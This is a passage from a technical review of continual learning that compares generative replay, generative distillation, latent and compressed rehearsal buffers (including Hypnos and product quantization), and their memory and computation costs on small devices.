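Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, studied this problem mathematically and in experiments. A generator usually learns by making its training examples as probable as possible. If generated images replace the real images $D_1$ of the first task, training makes the generated ones probable, although the real ones are still what matters in use. Zverev and colleagues express the resulting bias as

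$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\hat\theta}(D_1)}{p_{\theta}(D_1)}\right]$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the weights after training with generated images and $\theta$ the weights after training with real ones. If the first model gives the real data a tenth of the probability that the second does, the bias is $\ln 0.1$, or −2.3. It grows in size as the generated images move away from the real ones.

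Their main experiment used Flower102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They tested a diffusion model and a GAN called StyleGAN2, each in one version that produces flowers of a requested class and one that ignores classes. In the first stage, the generator trained on all the real photographs. It then produced an equally large set of images and trained on those, repeating this cycle for several stages.

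The Fréchet Inception Distance between the generated and real flowers rose over the stages until it was as large as the distance between the real flowers and the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. Another measure, which compares whole data sets, also rose for the diffusion models but stayed stable for the GANs, even though their images got worse.

The match between images and labels broke down faster. After each stage, the experimenters trained a classifier on the generated images, using the requested classes as labels, and tested it on real flowers. Within a few stages, accuracy fell close to chance, about 1% with 102 classes.

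This test is harsher than normal use because it used no real data after the first stage. In continual learning, each new task brings real images, which may help the generator keep producing realistic colours and textures. But the generator receives no more real images of an old task unless the stream returns to it, so the test is closer to normal use for the oldest tasks.

The near-random label accuracy also matters less for unsupervised learners, which do not use class labels. The rising distance from the real images is more relevant to them. Zverev and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their experiments do not establish how quickly it happens on other data. In the similar test by Shin and colleagues, the loss after four rounds of copying was only 0.25 points. That test used digits, which are much simpler than flowers, and its labels came from a trained solver instead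 of from the classes requested of the generator.

Zverev and colleagues also examined two existing replay methods under more normal conditions. One was DDGR, which uses a diffusion model and was tested on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks. A linear classifier could tell the features of real images from those of generated ones with at least 99.9% accuracy on every task. This included the first task, after which the generator had trained only on real images, so repeated generation did not cause the difference.

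The other was GAN Memory, tested on Flower102 split into six tasks. A classifier trained on flowers generated by GAN Memory mapped real flowers near the centre of its feature space, where networks tend to map inputs unlike their training data.

Near-perfect separation means that the network represents generated and real images differently, so maintaining performance on generated images from an old task does not guarantee maintaining it on real ones. The generated images were not necessarily poor, since a slight blur in all of them might be enough for a linear classifier to detect.

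### Distilling every denoising step

For diffusion models, passing on more than finished images can reduce these errors. *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (2023) observes that ordinary replay transfers knowledge only at the end of denoising. If the old model's images are imperfect, for instance because they were generated with few denoising steps to save time, the new model learns to reproduce the imperfections.

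Generative distillation also starts from generated images, but it adds noise to them and trains the new model to match the old model's noise prediction at every noise level:

$$\ell = \lVert \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

In ordinary replay, the target is the noise that the program added, and removing exactly that noise recovers the flawed image. The old model's prediction depends on everything it learned about which images could have produced the noisy one, so it is less tied to the flaws of one image. However, the old model is still the only source of information about old tasks, so replay cannot recover anything it has already forgotten.

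Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, combined generative distillation with a penalty on changes to important weights. The standard penalty, from a method called elastic weight consolidation, is

$$\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,(\theta-\theta^\ast)^{\mathsf T}F\,(\theta-\theta^\ast)$$

where $\theta^\ast$ is the weights after an earlier task and $\lambda$ sets the strength. $F$, the Fisher information matrix, has an entry for every pair of weights and measures how sensitive the old task is to changing them. It is far too large to store for most networks, so programs usually keep only its diagonal, which treats each weight separately.

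In diffusion models there is a better shortcut. When an image is almost entirely noise, the best prediction of that noise is roughly a scaled copy of the input, whatever the original picture. The gradients for different images therefore point in nearly the same direction, $\mu$, and $F$ is close to $c\,\mu\mu^{\mathsf T}$ for some number $c$. The penalty becomes

$$\tfrac{\lambda c}{2}\,\big(\mu^{\mathsf T}(\theta-\theta^\ast)\big)^2$$

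which takes only one stored vector the size of the network, besides the old weights. In a small diffusion model trained on digits, the diagonal captured almost none of $F$, while this approximation was close at medium and high noise levels.

The combined method nearly eliminated forgetting on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images. On ImageNet, the longest sequence tested, it more than halved forgetting compared with the alternatives, including replay without the penalty.

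### Keeping some real examples

A small store of real images addresses the problem more directly, because it gives each generator some old data that no earlier generator has altered. Two methods from 2025 do this for unlabeled, single-pass, task-free streams, and both keep at most 2,000 images.

Ye and Bors's *Lifelong Scalable Generative System via Online Maximum Mean Discrepancy* presents DEMU, a method that divides its store of images into small units and trains a diffusion model on the stored images together with each new batch of 64. A separate autoencoder provides features for comparing the units. When the current unit's features differ enough from those of all earlier units, DEMU freezes it and starts another. Within the current unit, it keeps the images that the autoencoder reconstructs worst. When the store is full, it finds the two most similar units and deletes the one that differs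 less from the rest.

*Online Task-Free Continual Learning via Dynamic Expansionable Memory Distribution* (Ye and Bors, 2025) introduces the second method, DEMD. It summarises each group of stored images by the mean and spread of their features and starts a new group when an incoming image is far from every existing mean. A separate short-term store holds other recent images and shrinks as these long-term groups need more room.

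The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) at the end of training. Each data set arrived as a sequence of five tasks, with two classes per task. LTS and LGM are older generative replay methods that do not use diffusion models. Ye and Bors gave them a buffer for incoming data so that they could run without task boundaries.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
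|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTS (generative replay) | 71.7 | 128.8 | 87.3 | 124.2 |
| LGM (generative replay) | 66.3 | 109.2 | 72.6 | 177.2 |
| Diffusion model, randomly chosen store | 63.3 | 82.2 | 87.2 | 106.2 |
| DEMU | 20.2 | 43.3 | 62.1 | 83.7 |
| DEMD | 23.6 | 40.2 | 59.4 | 73.3 |

The comparison with LTS and LGM varies the type of generator as well as whether examples are stored or generated, so it cannot separate the two effects. The comparison between DEMU and the randomly chosen store is more informative, because both use a diffusion model and up to 2,000 images. Choosing the images carefully lowered the distance by 22 to 43 points. This was a much larger effect than Yang and Ren found for encoders trained on video.

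A version of DEMU that adds another diffusion model when the data change did even better on all four data sets, but ended with five to seven models. Ye, Bors and Zhang (2025) also add diffusion components as the stream changes.

DEMU's single diffusion model never trains on its own output, so the method is strictly rehearsal, with a generator as the model being trained. Such a generator could give another network more varied examples than the 2,000 stored images, but the device would then have to store both the generator and the images.

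## What a rehearsal buffer costs and how far it can be compressed

A buffer of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images takes only 6 MB because each image is 32 by 32 pixels. Cameras produce larger images. At three bytes per pixel, a 128 by 128 colour image takes 49,152 bytes, so 7,000 of them take 344 MB. JPEG files would be several times smaller, but the device would have to decode them at every use. *Hypnos* (Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel, 2026) describes a system that stores 7,000 images as compressed features in 5.5 MB. The compression relies on a network whose early layers never change.

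### Capacity, data movement, extra training and working memory

Most measurements of these costs come from one supervised benchmark, CORe50, which consists of videos of 50 household objects. In the usual version, a network first learns ten of the objects. It then receives 390 batches, each with 300 labeled frames from a 15-second video of one object.

The memory a buffer needs is the number of stored examples times the size of each. Storing fewer examples is the simplest way to save memory, but it lowers accuracy. In *Reducing the stability gap for continual learning at the edge*, Wei, Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues reached 78.0% on CORe50 with 1,500 stored examples, 74.5% with 1,000 and 64.7% with 500. Giving rarer classes more weight in the loss raised accuracy with 500 examples to 74.5%, but identifying the rare classes requires labels. A small buffer also made training less stable. Accuracy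 on old objects dropped sharply whenever a new one arrived and then recovered, which would matter for a device that stays in use while it learns.

A small processor has a little fast memory on the chip and keeps anything larger in external memory chips. Guedes and colleagues note that accessing external memory takes orders of magnitude more energy than arithmetic. Sending a bit along a wire means charging or discharging the wire, so longer wires take more energy. Inside a processor, a number may travel less than a millimetre from its register to the multiplier. From an external chip, it travels centimetres through pins and circuit-board tracks much bulkier than on-chip wires. DRAM, the most common kind of external memory, also has to read and rewrite a whole row of thousands of cells to deliver a few bytes.

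One pass over the 7,000 raw images moves 344 MB. Madaan and colleagues trained their self-supervised networks for 200 passes, which would move 69 GB, compared with 1.1 GB for the compressed features.

Replay also adds computation to training. In *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning*, Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues (2019) used batches of 128 images, of which 21 were new and 107 came from the buffer. If the stored examples are raw images, this takes about six times as much computation as training on the new images alone. The ratio depends on how many stored examples the program draws for each new one, so a larger buffer doesn't necessarily require more computation.

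Finally, training needs working memory for the weights, their gradients and the outputs of the layers that the gradient calculation passes through. This calculation runs backwards from the loss, so the device has to hold each output until the calculation reaches it. In *Memory-Latency-Accuracy Trade-offs for Continual Learning*, Ravaglia, Rusci and colleagues (2020) separated working memory from the capacity needed to store the buffer, using a simulated low-power chip with eight cores. In one configuration, the buffer took about 200 MB and training took 70 MB of working memory. More than 60% of that working memory held data from the 300 new images. The buffer changes rarely, so it could be stored in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power and could be switched off between training sessions.

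### Latent replay

The early layers of an image network detect simple patterns such as edges and textures, which are useful for many kinds of picture. Latent replay freezes or nearly freezes these layers after initial training and stores their output instead of the image. It works as follows:

1. A new image passes through the early layers once, and the program keeps the resulting features.
2. The program draws stored features from the buffer and adds them to the new ones.
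3. The combined batch passes through the later layers, which produce the loss.
4. The gradient calculation runs back only as far as the point where the stored features entered.
5. Some of the new features go into the buffer.

Replayed examples skip the early layers in both directions, which saves computation. The choice of layer determines how much it saves and how much of the network can still learn. Pellegrini and colleagues compared several layers of MobileNetV1, a small image network, with 1,500 examples in the buffer:

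| What the buffer stores | Values per image | Computation per replayed image | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 49,152 | 100% | 77.3% |
| Features from the first layer of the fifth block | 32,768 | 59% | 72.8% |
| Features from the middle of that block | 32,768 | 32% | 72.2% |
| Features from the end of that block | 8,192 | 14% | 65.2% |
| Features just before the classifier | 1,024 | 0.03% | 59.8% |

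Without any replay, accuracy was about 56%, so the smallest buffer added only about four points. But training was so fast that a phone app using this setting with 500 stored examples finished less than a second after the user had filmed an object for 20 seconds.

The middle setting stores a third fewer values than raw images but can take more memory. A colour value takes one byte, while a network normally computes features as 32-bit numbers, which take four. At that precision, the features of one image take 131 kB, nearly three times as much as its pixels. This explains the 200 MB in the simulation by Ravaglia and colleagues, who used the same setting. They give about 300 MB for raw images, which also corresponds to four bytes per value. At the usual one byte, 1,500 images would take 74 MB. Latent replay from a middle layer therefore saves computation but may save no memory unless the program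 also compresses the features.

In the simulation, training the whole network on raw images took 318 minutes for one new object and gave 77.3% accuracy. The middle setting took 98 minutes and gave 72.2%, while training only the last layer took 867 milliseconds and gave 58%.

Stored features can also become outdated. Pellegrini and colleagues froze the early weights after the first batch but let the layers' normalisation statistics, which rescale features to a standard range, keep adapting to new images, so an image seen early on would have produced slightly different features later. To test the effect, they stored the images instead and recomputed their features, with the early weights still frozen. Accuracy came close to that of ordinary rehearsal, so most of the loss in the middle setting came from outdated features. Freezing the statistics as well kept the features valid but gave a lower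 final accuracy.

### Fewer bits per feature

Quantization stores each feature as a small whole number instead of a 32-bit one. The program chooses a step size $s$ and an offset $z$, and converts a feature $x$ into

$$q = \mathrm{round}(x/s) + z, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad x \approx s\,(q - z)$$

Any result outside the available range becomes the nearest number inside it. Suppose features range from 0 to 6 and the program uses eight bits, which allow 256 levels. With $z = 0$, the step is 6/255, or about 0.0235. A feature of 2.5 becomes 106, which decodes to 2.494. For features within the range, the error is at most half a step, about 0.012.

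Storing each value in eight bits instead of 32 cuts the buffer's memory to a quarter. Ravaglia, Rusci and colleagues (2021), in *A TinyML Platform for On-Device Continual Learning with Quantized Latent Replays*, found that this lowered accuracy on CORe50 by only 0.26 points with 3,000 stored examples. Seven-bit storage took an eighth less memory than eight-bit storage but lowered accuracy by up to 5%. Each removed bit doubles the gap between representable values, and with it the largest rounding error, which limits how far this kind of compression can go.

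Another option is to make many features exactly zero, since long runs of zeros compress well. Pellegrini and colleagues added a penalty on large features during the first batch, which reduced the share of non-zero features from 52% to 37% without lowering accuracy. They expected a tenfold saving from combining this with quantization and file compression, but did not test it.

### Product quantization

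Product quantization compresses further by storing groups of features together. Hypnos applies it to the output of layer 15 of MobileNetV3, another small image network. For one image, this output is a grid of 49 positions with 160 features each, or 7,840 numbers, which take up 31.3 kB at four bytes per number.

Before deployment, a program cuts the 160 features into 16 groups of ten. For each group, it runs K-means on many examples to find 256 typical patterns of ten numbers, which form a codebook. The device then stores a new image in three steps:

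1. It cuts the features at each position into the same 16 groups.
2. For each group, it finds the most similar pattern in the codebook.
3. It stores only the number of that pattern, from 0 to 255, which takes one byte.

Suppose for simplicity that a group has two features and the codebook contains the patterns (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), numbered 0 to 3. The features (0.9, 0.2) are closest to pattern 1, so the device stores a 1. To decode it, the program looks up pattern 1 and gets (1, 0). The exact values 0.9 and 0.2 are lost.

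In Hypnos, 16 bytes describe each position and 784 bytes describe the whole image. Guedes and colleagues call this a 40-fold compression, but that is relative to 32-bit features. Plain eight-bit quantization would already save a factor of four, and product quantization saves another factor of ten. The whole comparison for 7,000 images looks like this:

| Stored form | Size per image | Size of buffer | What it gives up |
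|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 49.2 kB | 344 MB | Nothing |
| Layer-15 features, 32 bits each | 31.3 kB | 219 MB | Further training of the early layers |
| The same features, 8 bits each | 7.8 kB | 55 MB | Also small differences between values |
| Product-quantized codes | 784 bytes | 5.5 MB | Also any pattern missing from the codebooks |

The codebooks contain 40,960 numbers, or about 41 kB at one byte each. Encoding an image means comparing each of its 784 groups with 256 patterns, which takes about two million multiplications. Decoding is only a table lookup.

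In the Hypnos experiments, product quantization reduced accuracy modestly, by 0.7 to 2.4 points, depending on the layer and the precision of the network. Accuracy fell by 13 points when Wei and colleagues cut the number of examples by two-thirds, although in a different system. If memory is tight, compressing the examples seems much better than discarding most of them, at least until the buffer is large enough that more examples add little.

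### The quantized latent replay platform of 2021

Ravaglia and colleagues built their 2021 platform around VEGA, a prototype ten-core chip. The frozen early layers ran with eight-bit numbers, and the later layers trained with 32-bit numbers. The chip ran the training operations 65 times as fast as a common low-power microcontroller and used 37 times less energy.

In its CORe50 results, accuracy was 75.2% with a 98.3 MB buffer of features from a middle layer, but only 67.2% with a 3 MB buffer of features from near the end of the network. The larger buffer's size matches 3,000 examples of 32,768 values, stored at one byte per value. Each value had only seven bits, so tighter packing would have reduced the buffer to 86 MB. Other settings kept total memory below 64 MB, but both of these buffers had to be stored off-chip.

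### Hypnos: a device and its charger

Hypnos splits learning between a battery-powered device and its charger. Its design follows SIESTA, an earlier algorithm that alternates between quick updates and longer periods of replay. Guedes and colleagues call the two phases wake and sleep.

During the wake phase, the device learns from one labelled image at a time. The frozen first part of the network computes the layer-15 features, which the device compresses into a 784-byte code and stores for later. The remaining layers turn the features into a final vector, and the device uses it to update the prototype of the image's class, which is the running mean of the vectors for that class. The device classifies a new image by finding the nearest prototype. These steps need no gradients and use only on-chip memory.

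The sleep phase begins when the user puts the device on its charger. The charger copies the new codes into its own buffer of 7,000 examples, decodes a selection of them, and uses gradient training to update the layers after layer 15 and the classifier. It then writes the new weights back to the device. The charger needs about 10 MB of memory, including 5.5 MB for the buffer.

The following table compares Hypnos with the 2021 platform on CORe50. In one version of Hypnos the network computes with 8-bit features, and in the other with 16-bit features.

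| | 2021, large buffer | 2021, small buffer | Hypnos, 8-bit | Hypnos, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.2% | 67.2% | 78.6% | 81.6% |
| Buffer | 98.3 MB | 3 MB | 5.5 MB, in charger | 5.5 MB, in charger |
| Operations per learning step | 7.70 billion | 5 million | 343 million, in charger | 343 million, in charger |
| Time per image on the device | 8.4 s | 0.07 s | 7.79 s | 10.54 s |
| Power of the device | 62 mW | 62 mW | 33.3 mW | 33.3 mW |

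Hypnos therefore needs 22 times less computation per learning step than the more accurate version of the 2021 platform, and it takes 3.8 times fewer steps. The small-buffer version needs far less computation per step than either, but its accuracy is more than 11 points below Hypnos's.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the two-phase design, because Hypnos also uses a newer network. Guedes and colleagues did compare SIESTA with ordinary latent replay using the same network and the same buffer of 7,000 examples. SIESTA was at least as accurate whichever layer supplied the features, and it needed less computation.

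The 8-bit version ran on a programmable test chip, where its accuracy and number of clock cycles were measured. Its power use and chip area of 9.43 square millimetres are estimates from a computer-generated circuit design. An ordinary processor on the same test board, running the standard training software PyTorch, served as the charger.

Hypnos is also slow. At 7.79 seconds per image, the device needs 39 minutes to process one 15-second video, and more than ten days for the 117,000 images that follow the first batch. Its on-chip memory for new codes, about 124 kB, has room for the codes of only about 158 images between charges. That may be enough for a device that learns a few new objects a day, but not for one that learns from continuous video.

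Hypnos is good evidence that 7,000 useful examples can fit into 5.5 MB, but much weaker evidence that a milliwatt device can replay them, because the charger holds the buffer and does all the gradient training. The system also depends on labels, which determine which prototype moves during the wake phase. Without them, the device would have to choose the nearest prototype, and new kinds of input could pull old prototypes away from their classes, as happened in the self-organizing maps that Vaidya and colleagues tested.

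### Object detection within 100 kB

A few researchers have tried to fit a useful buffer into the on-chip memory of a microcontroller. Wilson (2026), in *AHC*, proposes one for object detection, in which a network must locate and name the objects in an image. Storing a middle layer's features for one image would take about 50 kB, so the method averages them over all positions to get 64 numbers, then compresses those to ten. Each stored example then takes 88 bytes, 40 for the features and 48 for data such as the object's class and position.

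Wilson specifies a buffer of 6,000 examples and a hard limit of 100 kB, but 6,000 examples of 88 bytes take 528 kB. By the paper's own calculation, only 1,163 fit within the limit. The 48-byte figure is also doubtful, because the listed items add up to 40.

Averaging over positions discards information about where objects are. Replay can therefore help the network remember what old objects look like, but not how to locate them. The paper reports no accuracy for the method because its results tables are still empty.

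A companion paper, *Latent Replay Detection* (Wilson, 2026), does report results. Its method stores about 150 bytes per example, so more than 400 examples fit into 64 kB. On CORe50, split into five tasks of ten classes, it reached a mean average precision of 40.4%, compared with 28.4% for training without protection against forgetting. This score combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. Forgetting was still 66.7%, compared with 85.3% without protection.

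These figures deserve caution because a table elsewhere in the paper gives the same combination of techniques a precision of 52.1% and forgetting of only 4.3%, without explaining the difference. Training also ran on a desktop graphics processor, and Wilson estimated the microcontrollers' speed and energy use by calculation. The two papers show that hundreds of heavily compressed examples can fit into on-chip memory, but not that a microcontroller can learn well from them.

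In one of the companion paper's tests, storing 115 examples of 128 numbers each in 64 kB of memory gave a precision of 50.1%, while storing 910 examples of 16 numbers each gave 42.8%. If the result is reliable, a device can compress its examples too much, and would sometimes do better storing fewer examples in more detail.

### The buffer compared with training memory

Much research on learning with small devices tries to reduce the memory that the gradient calculation needs. Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues (2026), in *What changes after deployment?*, argue that this often addresses the wrong problem. Their May 2026 survey covers about 70 systems for microcontrollers and similar hardware, and divides each system's memory use into four parts:

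$$M = M_{\text{features}} + M_{\text{buffer}} + M_{\text{training}} + M_{\text{model}}$$

The memory is divided into four parts: the network that extracts features, the buffer, training, and the model that learns from the features. According to the survey, the buffer is often the largest, yet many papers report only the memory for training and the model. All the continual learning systems in the survey use a buffer, and Pavan and colleagues conclude that the gradient calculation is unlikely to be the bottleneck in such systems.

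The hardware studies mostly agree that the buffer takes more memory than training. In the 2020 simulation, the buffer took 200 MB and training took 70 MB. In Hypnos, after 40-fold compression, the buffer takes slightly more than half of the charger's memory. Compression can therefore shrink the buffer until training uses about as much memory.

However, nearly all the continual learning systems in the survey freeze the feature extractor and train only a small model on top of it, so the gradient calculation covers few layers and needs little memory. An encoder that learns without labels needs more memory for this calculation if all of its layers have to train.

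### What self-supervised training adds

Self-supervised methods usually process two altered views of each image, which doubles the computation per step, and they tend to train for much longer. Pellegrini and colleagues made four passes over each batch, while training for 200 passes with two views processes each image 400 times, a hundred times as often. Masip and colleagues also count large batches and extra components among the overheads. One such component is a momentum encoder, a second copy of the network that supplies the training targets and whose weights slowly follow those of the first. It requires memory for its weights and computation for another run through the network. Distillation from an earlier version of the encoder, a common protection against forgetting, also requires at least one extra run.

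Replay can increase working memory use by much more than the size of the buffer. For one image of 128 by 128 pixels, the first 15 layers of MobileNetV1 produce 1.33 million values, according to the layer sizes that Pellegrini and colleagues list. These take 5.3 MB at four bytes each. SCALE, the single-pass method of Yu and colleagues, processes 512 views per step. Holding the outputs of those layers for 512 views of this size would take 2.7 GB, eight times as much as 7,000 raw images.

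A program can reduce the memory needed for training by discarding some layer outputs and recomputing them later, which takes more time. With a supervised loss, it can also process the images a few at a time and add up the gradients, because each image has its own loss. This is harder with SimCLR or Barlow Twins, whose losses depend on the whole batch. SimSiam compares only the two views of each image, so its batches are easier to split, although layers that normalise across the batch would behave differently.

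Latent replay would avoid most of this overhead, but it does not fit easily with self-supervised training. A buffer of layer-15 features has no pixels, so the program cannot make new views by cropping and recolouring images. It could crop the grid of features but has no simple way to recolour it. It could instead make two views of each image in advance and store their codes, which would take 11 MB for 7,000 images. Training would then reuse the same two views on every pass, which would probably increase the risk of overfitting to the buffer.

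Neither the 2021 platform nor Hypnos tests such a combination, because both train with labels. Pavan and colleagues found that papers proposing new methods uniformly assumed enough labelled data, although labels are often what real devices lack most. Some devices do learn without human labels. Small drones, for example, have used a second sensor to supply the right answers while adapting to a new environment. But the survey's examples of this involve a single change after deployment, not a long sequence of tasks.

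### What frozen layers assume

Compressed buffers work only if the frozen early layers remain suitable for everything the device will encounter. Pavan and colleagues attribute the popularity of freezing layers to hardware limits rather than to any advantage in learning. For CORe50, it is fairly safe to assume that the early layers will remain suitable, because the networks were first trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs and the benchmark also shows everyday objects, such as scissors and mobile phones.

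A car's camera could produce images that differ more from the original training data. If the early layers learned mainly from daylight photographs, they might give a pedestrian in dark clothes at night the same features as the empty road. The later layers could not then learn to separate the two, even by replaying stored features, because those features would lack the difference too. If the buffer held raw images, the early layers could learn to detect the difference.

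Product quantization adds another assumption, that codebooks built from data collected before deployment will fit later images. When a new kind of image produces an unfamiliar group of features, the device stores the nearest of the 256 patterns, even if none is close. The stored example may then resemble the old data more than the original image did.

Unfreezing the early layers would let them adapt but make the stored features outdated. In experiments by Pellegrini and colleagues, the damage stayed limited when the early layers changed slowly enough for fresh examples to replace the old ones in time. Relying on replacement is a poor fit for long-term memory, since the oldest examples are both the most outdated and the most in need of protection through replay. A device could keep some raw images and recompute their features after each change, but only about 112 would fit in the space of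 7,000 compressed examples.

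## What generative replay costs in memory and computation

Generators are usually chosen over buffers because a generator takes the same memory however many examples it produces, while a buffer takes more with every example it stores. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026) describes generative replay as a method that saves storage but requires extra training and sampling. The saving depends on the sizes of the generator and the buffer it replaces.

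### When a generator takes less memory than a buffer

A generator with 10 million 32-bit weights would take up 40 MB, enough space for about 810 raw colour images of 128 by 128 pixels or 51,000 of the 784-byte codes that Hypnos stores.

A generator that learns on the device needs more memory during training. The widely used Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. With the weight and its gradient, that makes four numbers per weight, or 160 MB for a generator whose weights take up 40 MB. A frozen copy of the old generator, which supplies the replayed examples, adds another 40 MB. Training also requires memory for the layer outputs used to calculate the gradients.

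| 10-million-weight generator | Memory | Raw images in the same space | 784-byte codes in the same space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 40 MB | 810 | 51,000 |
| Training with Adam | 160 MB | 3,300 | 204,000 |
| Training with Adam, plus the frozen copy | 200 MB | 4,100 | 255,000 |

Let $G$ be the generator's memory in bytes, $s$ the size of one stored example, and $M$ the number of stored examples that would protect the network equally well. The generator saves memory only if

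$$M s > G$$

The 7,000 examples in Hypnos would take 344 MB as raw images, so this generator would save memory even during training. But they take only 5.5 MB as compressed codes, and training the generator takes 36 times as much memory. A 5.5 MB generator could have only 1.4 million weights at 32 bits each. Storing each weight in eight bits would save memory, but 10 million weights would still take 10 MB.

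It is fairer to compare compressed features with a generator that also produces features. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) describes one such method, Latent Generative Replay, as suitable for devices with few resources because its outputs have few dimensions. The rule also assumes that $G$ stays fixed, but methods such as EEC add a decoder for every task.

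Rios and Itti (2018), in *Closed-Loop Memory GAN for Continual Learning*, compared a generator with a buffer of the same size in supervised experiments. Their system, CloGAN, trains a GAN on new images, a small buffer of real old images and the GAN's own output. The generator has 1.6 million weights, or 6.4 MB, which they equate to 2,572 colour images or 6,226 grey ones. They also tested a version that generates old images from a frozen copy of the generator, which takes another 6.4 MB. The table gives percentage accuracy for small buffers holding 1% or 5% of the data.

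| What the memory holds | Letters, 1% | Letters, 5% | House numbers, 1% | House numbers, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and small buffer | 79.1 | 83.5 | 73.1 | 79.3 |
| Larger buffer, same total memory | 77.4 | 78.7 | 73.3 | 73.8 |
| Generator, frozen copy and small buffer | 81.9 | 87.2 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
| Generator and larger buffer, same total memory | 82.6 | 87.9 | 81.0 | 83.7 |

The generator gave better results than real images stored in the same amount of memory in three of the four comparisons, and made almost no difference in the fourth. The frozen copy did worse than real images in the same space in all four. However, these comparisons understate the generator's memory use because they count only its weights. Training it also requires memory for gradients and for a second network that tells real images from generated ones, and that memory could have held more real images.

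### How the cost grows with the number of tasks

Suppose that all tasks are the same size and that training on one task's data costs one unit. If the generator replays every old task in full, the cost grows as it does for a model that retrains on all its data after each task. The total for $T$ tasks is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

If training on each task's own data takes one unit of computation, and each new task also requires replaying an equal amount of data for every earlier task, ten tasks take 55 units, compared with 10 without replay. Krawczyk and Gepperth (2023), in *Adiabatic replay for continual learning*, object that even a small addition to a large body of knowledge then requires a great deal of replay. Rehearsal, which replays stored examples, can have the same problem. *Generative Models from the perspective of Continual Learning* (2018) points out that with either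 method, the model must train on more examples with each new task. But a fixed-size buffer limits the number of different examples available for replay, while a generator does not.

A program can instead use equal amounts of new and replayed data, whatever the number of old tasks. It then processes one unit of data for the first task, which has nothing to replay, and two for each later task, or 19 units for ten tasks. Lesort sees this constant workload as a major advantage of generators that can produce examples of a requested class. But each old task gets fewer examples. During the tenth task, nine old tasks share one unit of replay, so each gets a ninth of what full replay would give it. Increasing the weight of replayed examples in the loss can make up for their smaller number but not for their reduced variety.

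Krawczyk and Gepperth try to replay only what the model would otherwise forget as it learns new data. Their generator is a mixture of 400 bell curves, each covering a small region of the data. For every new example, the program finds the curves most likely to have produced it and draws a replayed example from one of them. When the model learns 9s after 0s, 4s and 6s, it replays mostly 4s, which look similar, and no 0s. The 0s don't need to be replayed because training changes only the curves close to the new data. This would not work in an ordinary deep network, where all inputs share the same weights.

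For images of 28 by 28 pixels, the mixture takes about 2.5 MB at 32 bits per number, as much memory as about 3,200 raw images of digits. Drawing an example takes very little computation. The mixture learns without labels, but the classifier attached to it needs them. In the supervised tests, which ran on a desktop graphics card, the method did better than replay from a variational autoencoder. The tests used only small grey images of digits, letters and clothes, and Krawczyk and Gepperth acknowledge that a single layer of bell curves has limited capacity.

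### The cost of producing an example

One training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes through the network, one to compute the output and the equivalent of roughly two to compute the gradient. A variational autoencoder or GAN produces an image in one forward pass, or about a third of a training step. A diffusion model that removes noise in 50 steps needs 50 forward passes, which take about as much computation as 17 training steps on a network of the same size.

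The table shows the number of passes for each new example when the program pairs it with one replayed example, assuming the encoder and generator are the same size.

| Method | Training the encoder | Training the generator | Producing the old example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| Rehearsal | 6 | – | – | 6 |
| One-pass generator | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Diffusion model, 50 passes | 6 | 6 | 50 | 62 |
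| Pretrained diffusion model, never updated | 6 | – | 50 | 56 |

A self-supervised encoder that processes two views of each image would need 12 passes instead of 6, but with a diffusion model, sampling would still account for most of the computation. Image generators are also often much larger than the encoder they are meant to protect from forgetting, so each of their passes takes more computation.

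The program can reduce the computation that sampling adds to each use by reusing generated images. If an image takes 50 passes to generate and is used 50 times, sampling adds an average of only one pass per use. But the device then has to store the generated images until training ends, so it still needs a temporary buffer.

*Progressive Latent Replay for efficient Generative Rehearsal* (2022) reduces training by replaying a network's internal features less often for the early layers. On CIFAR-100, split into ten supervised tasks, this took less computation than replaying features for every layer each time and gave higher accuracy. However, full replay was a weak baseline, reaching only 15.9% accuracy with one of the two networks tested.

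### Trajectory replay

Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Replay*, reduce the cost of sampling for flow models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. A flow model learns a velocity $b_t(x)$, which specifies how a noisy image $x$ should change at time $t$. To produce an image, the program starts with pure noise at $t=0$ and repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x + \Delta t \; b_t(x)$$

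until it reaches a finished image at $t=1$. Ordinary generative replay runs the old model all the way to $t=1$ and trains the new model on the result. Trajectory replay stops earlier:

1. The program picks a random time $t$ between 0 and 1.
2. It starts from noise and follows the frozen old model only as far as $t$, which gives a half-formed image $x_t$.
3. It computes the old model's velocity at $x_t$.
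4. It trains the new model to have the same velocity there, while also training it on new data.

The loss is

$$\lambda\,\lVert v_t(x_t) - b_t(x_t)\rVert^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\lVert v_t(x) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the new model's velocity and $\lambda$ sets how much the past counts. In the second term, $x_1$ is a real image from the new task, $x_0$ is noise and $x$ is a blend of the two.

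Since $t$ is 0.5 on average, trajectory replay takes an average of half the usual number of steps, plus one evaluation for the target velocity. If a finished image needs 50 evaluations, trajectory replay needs about 26. Total training computation fell by a factor of only 1.22 to 1.65, because training the new model takes as much computation as before.

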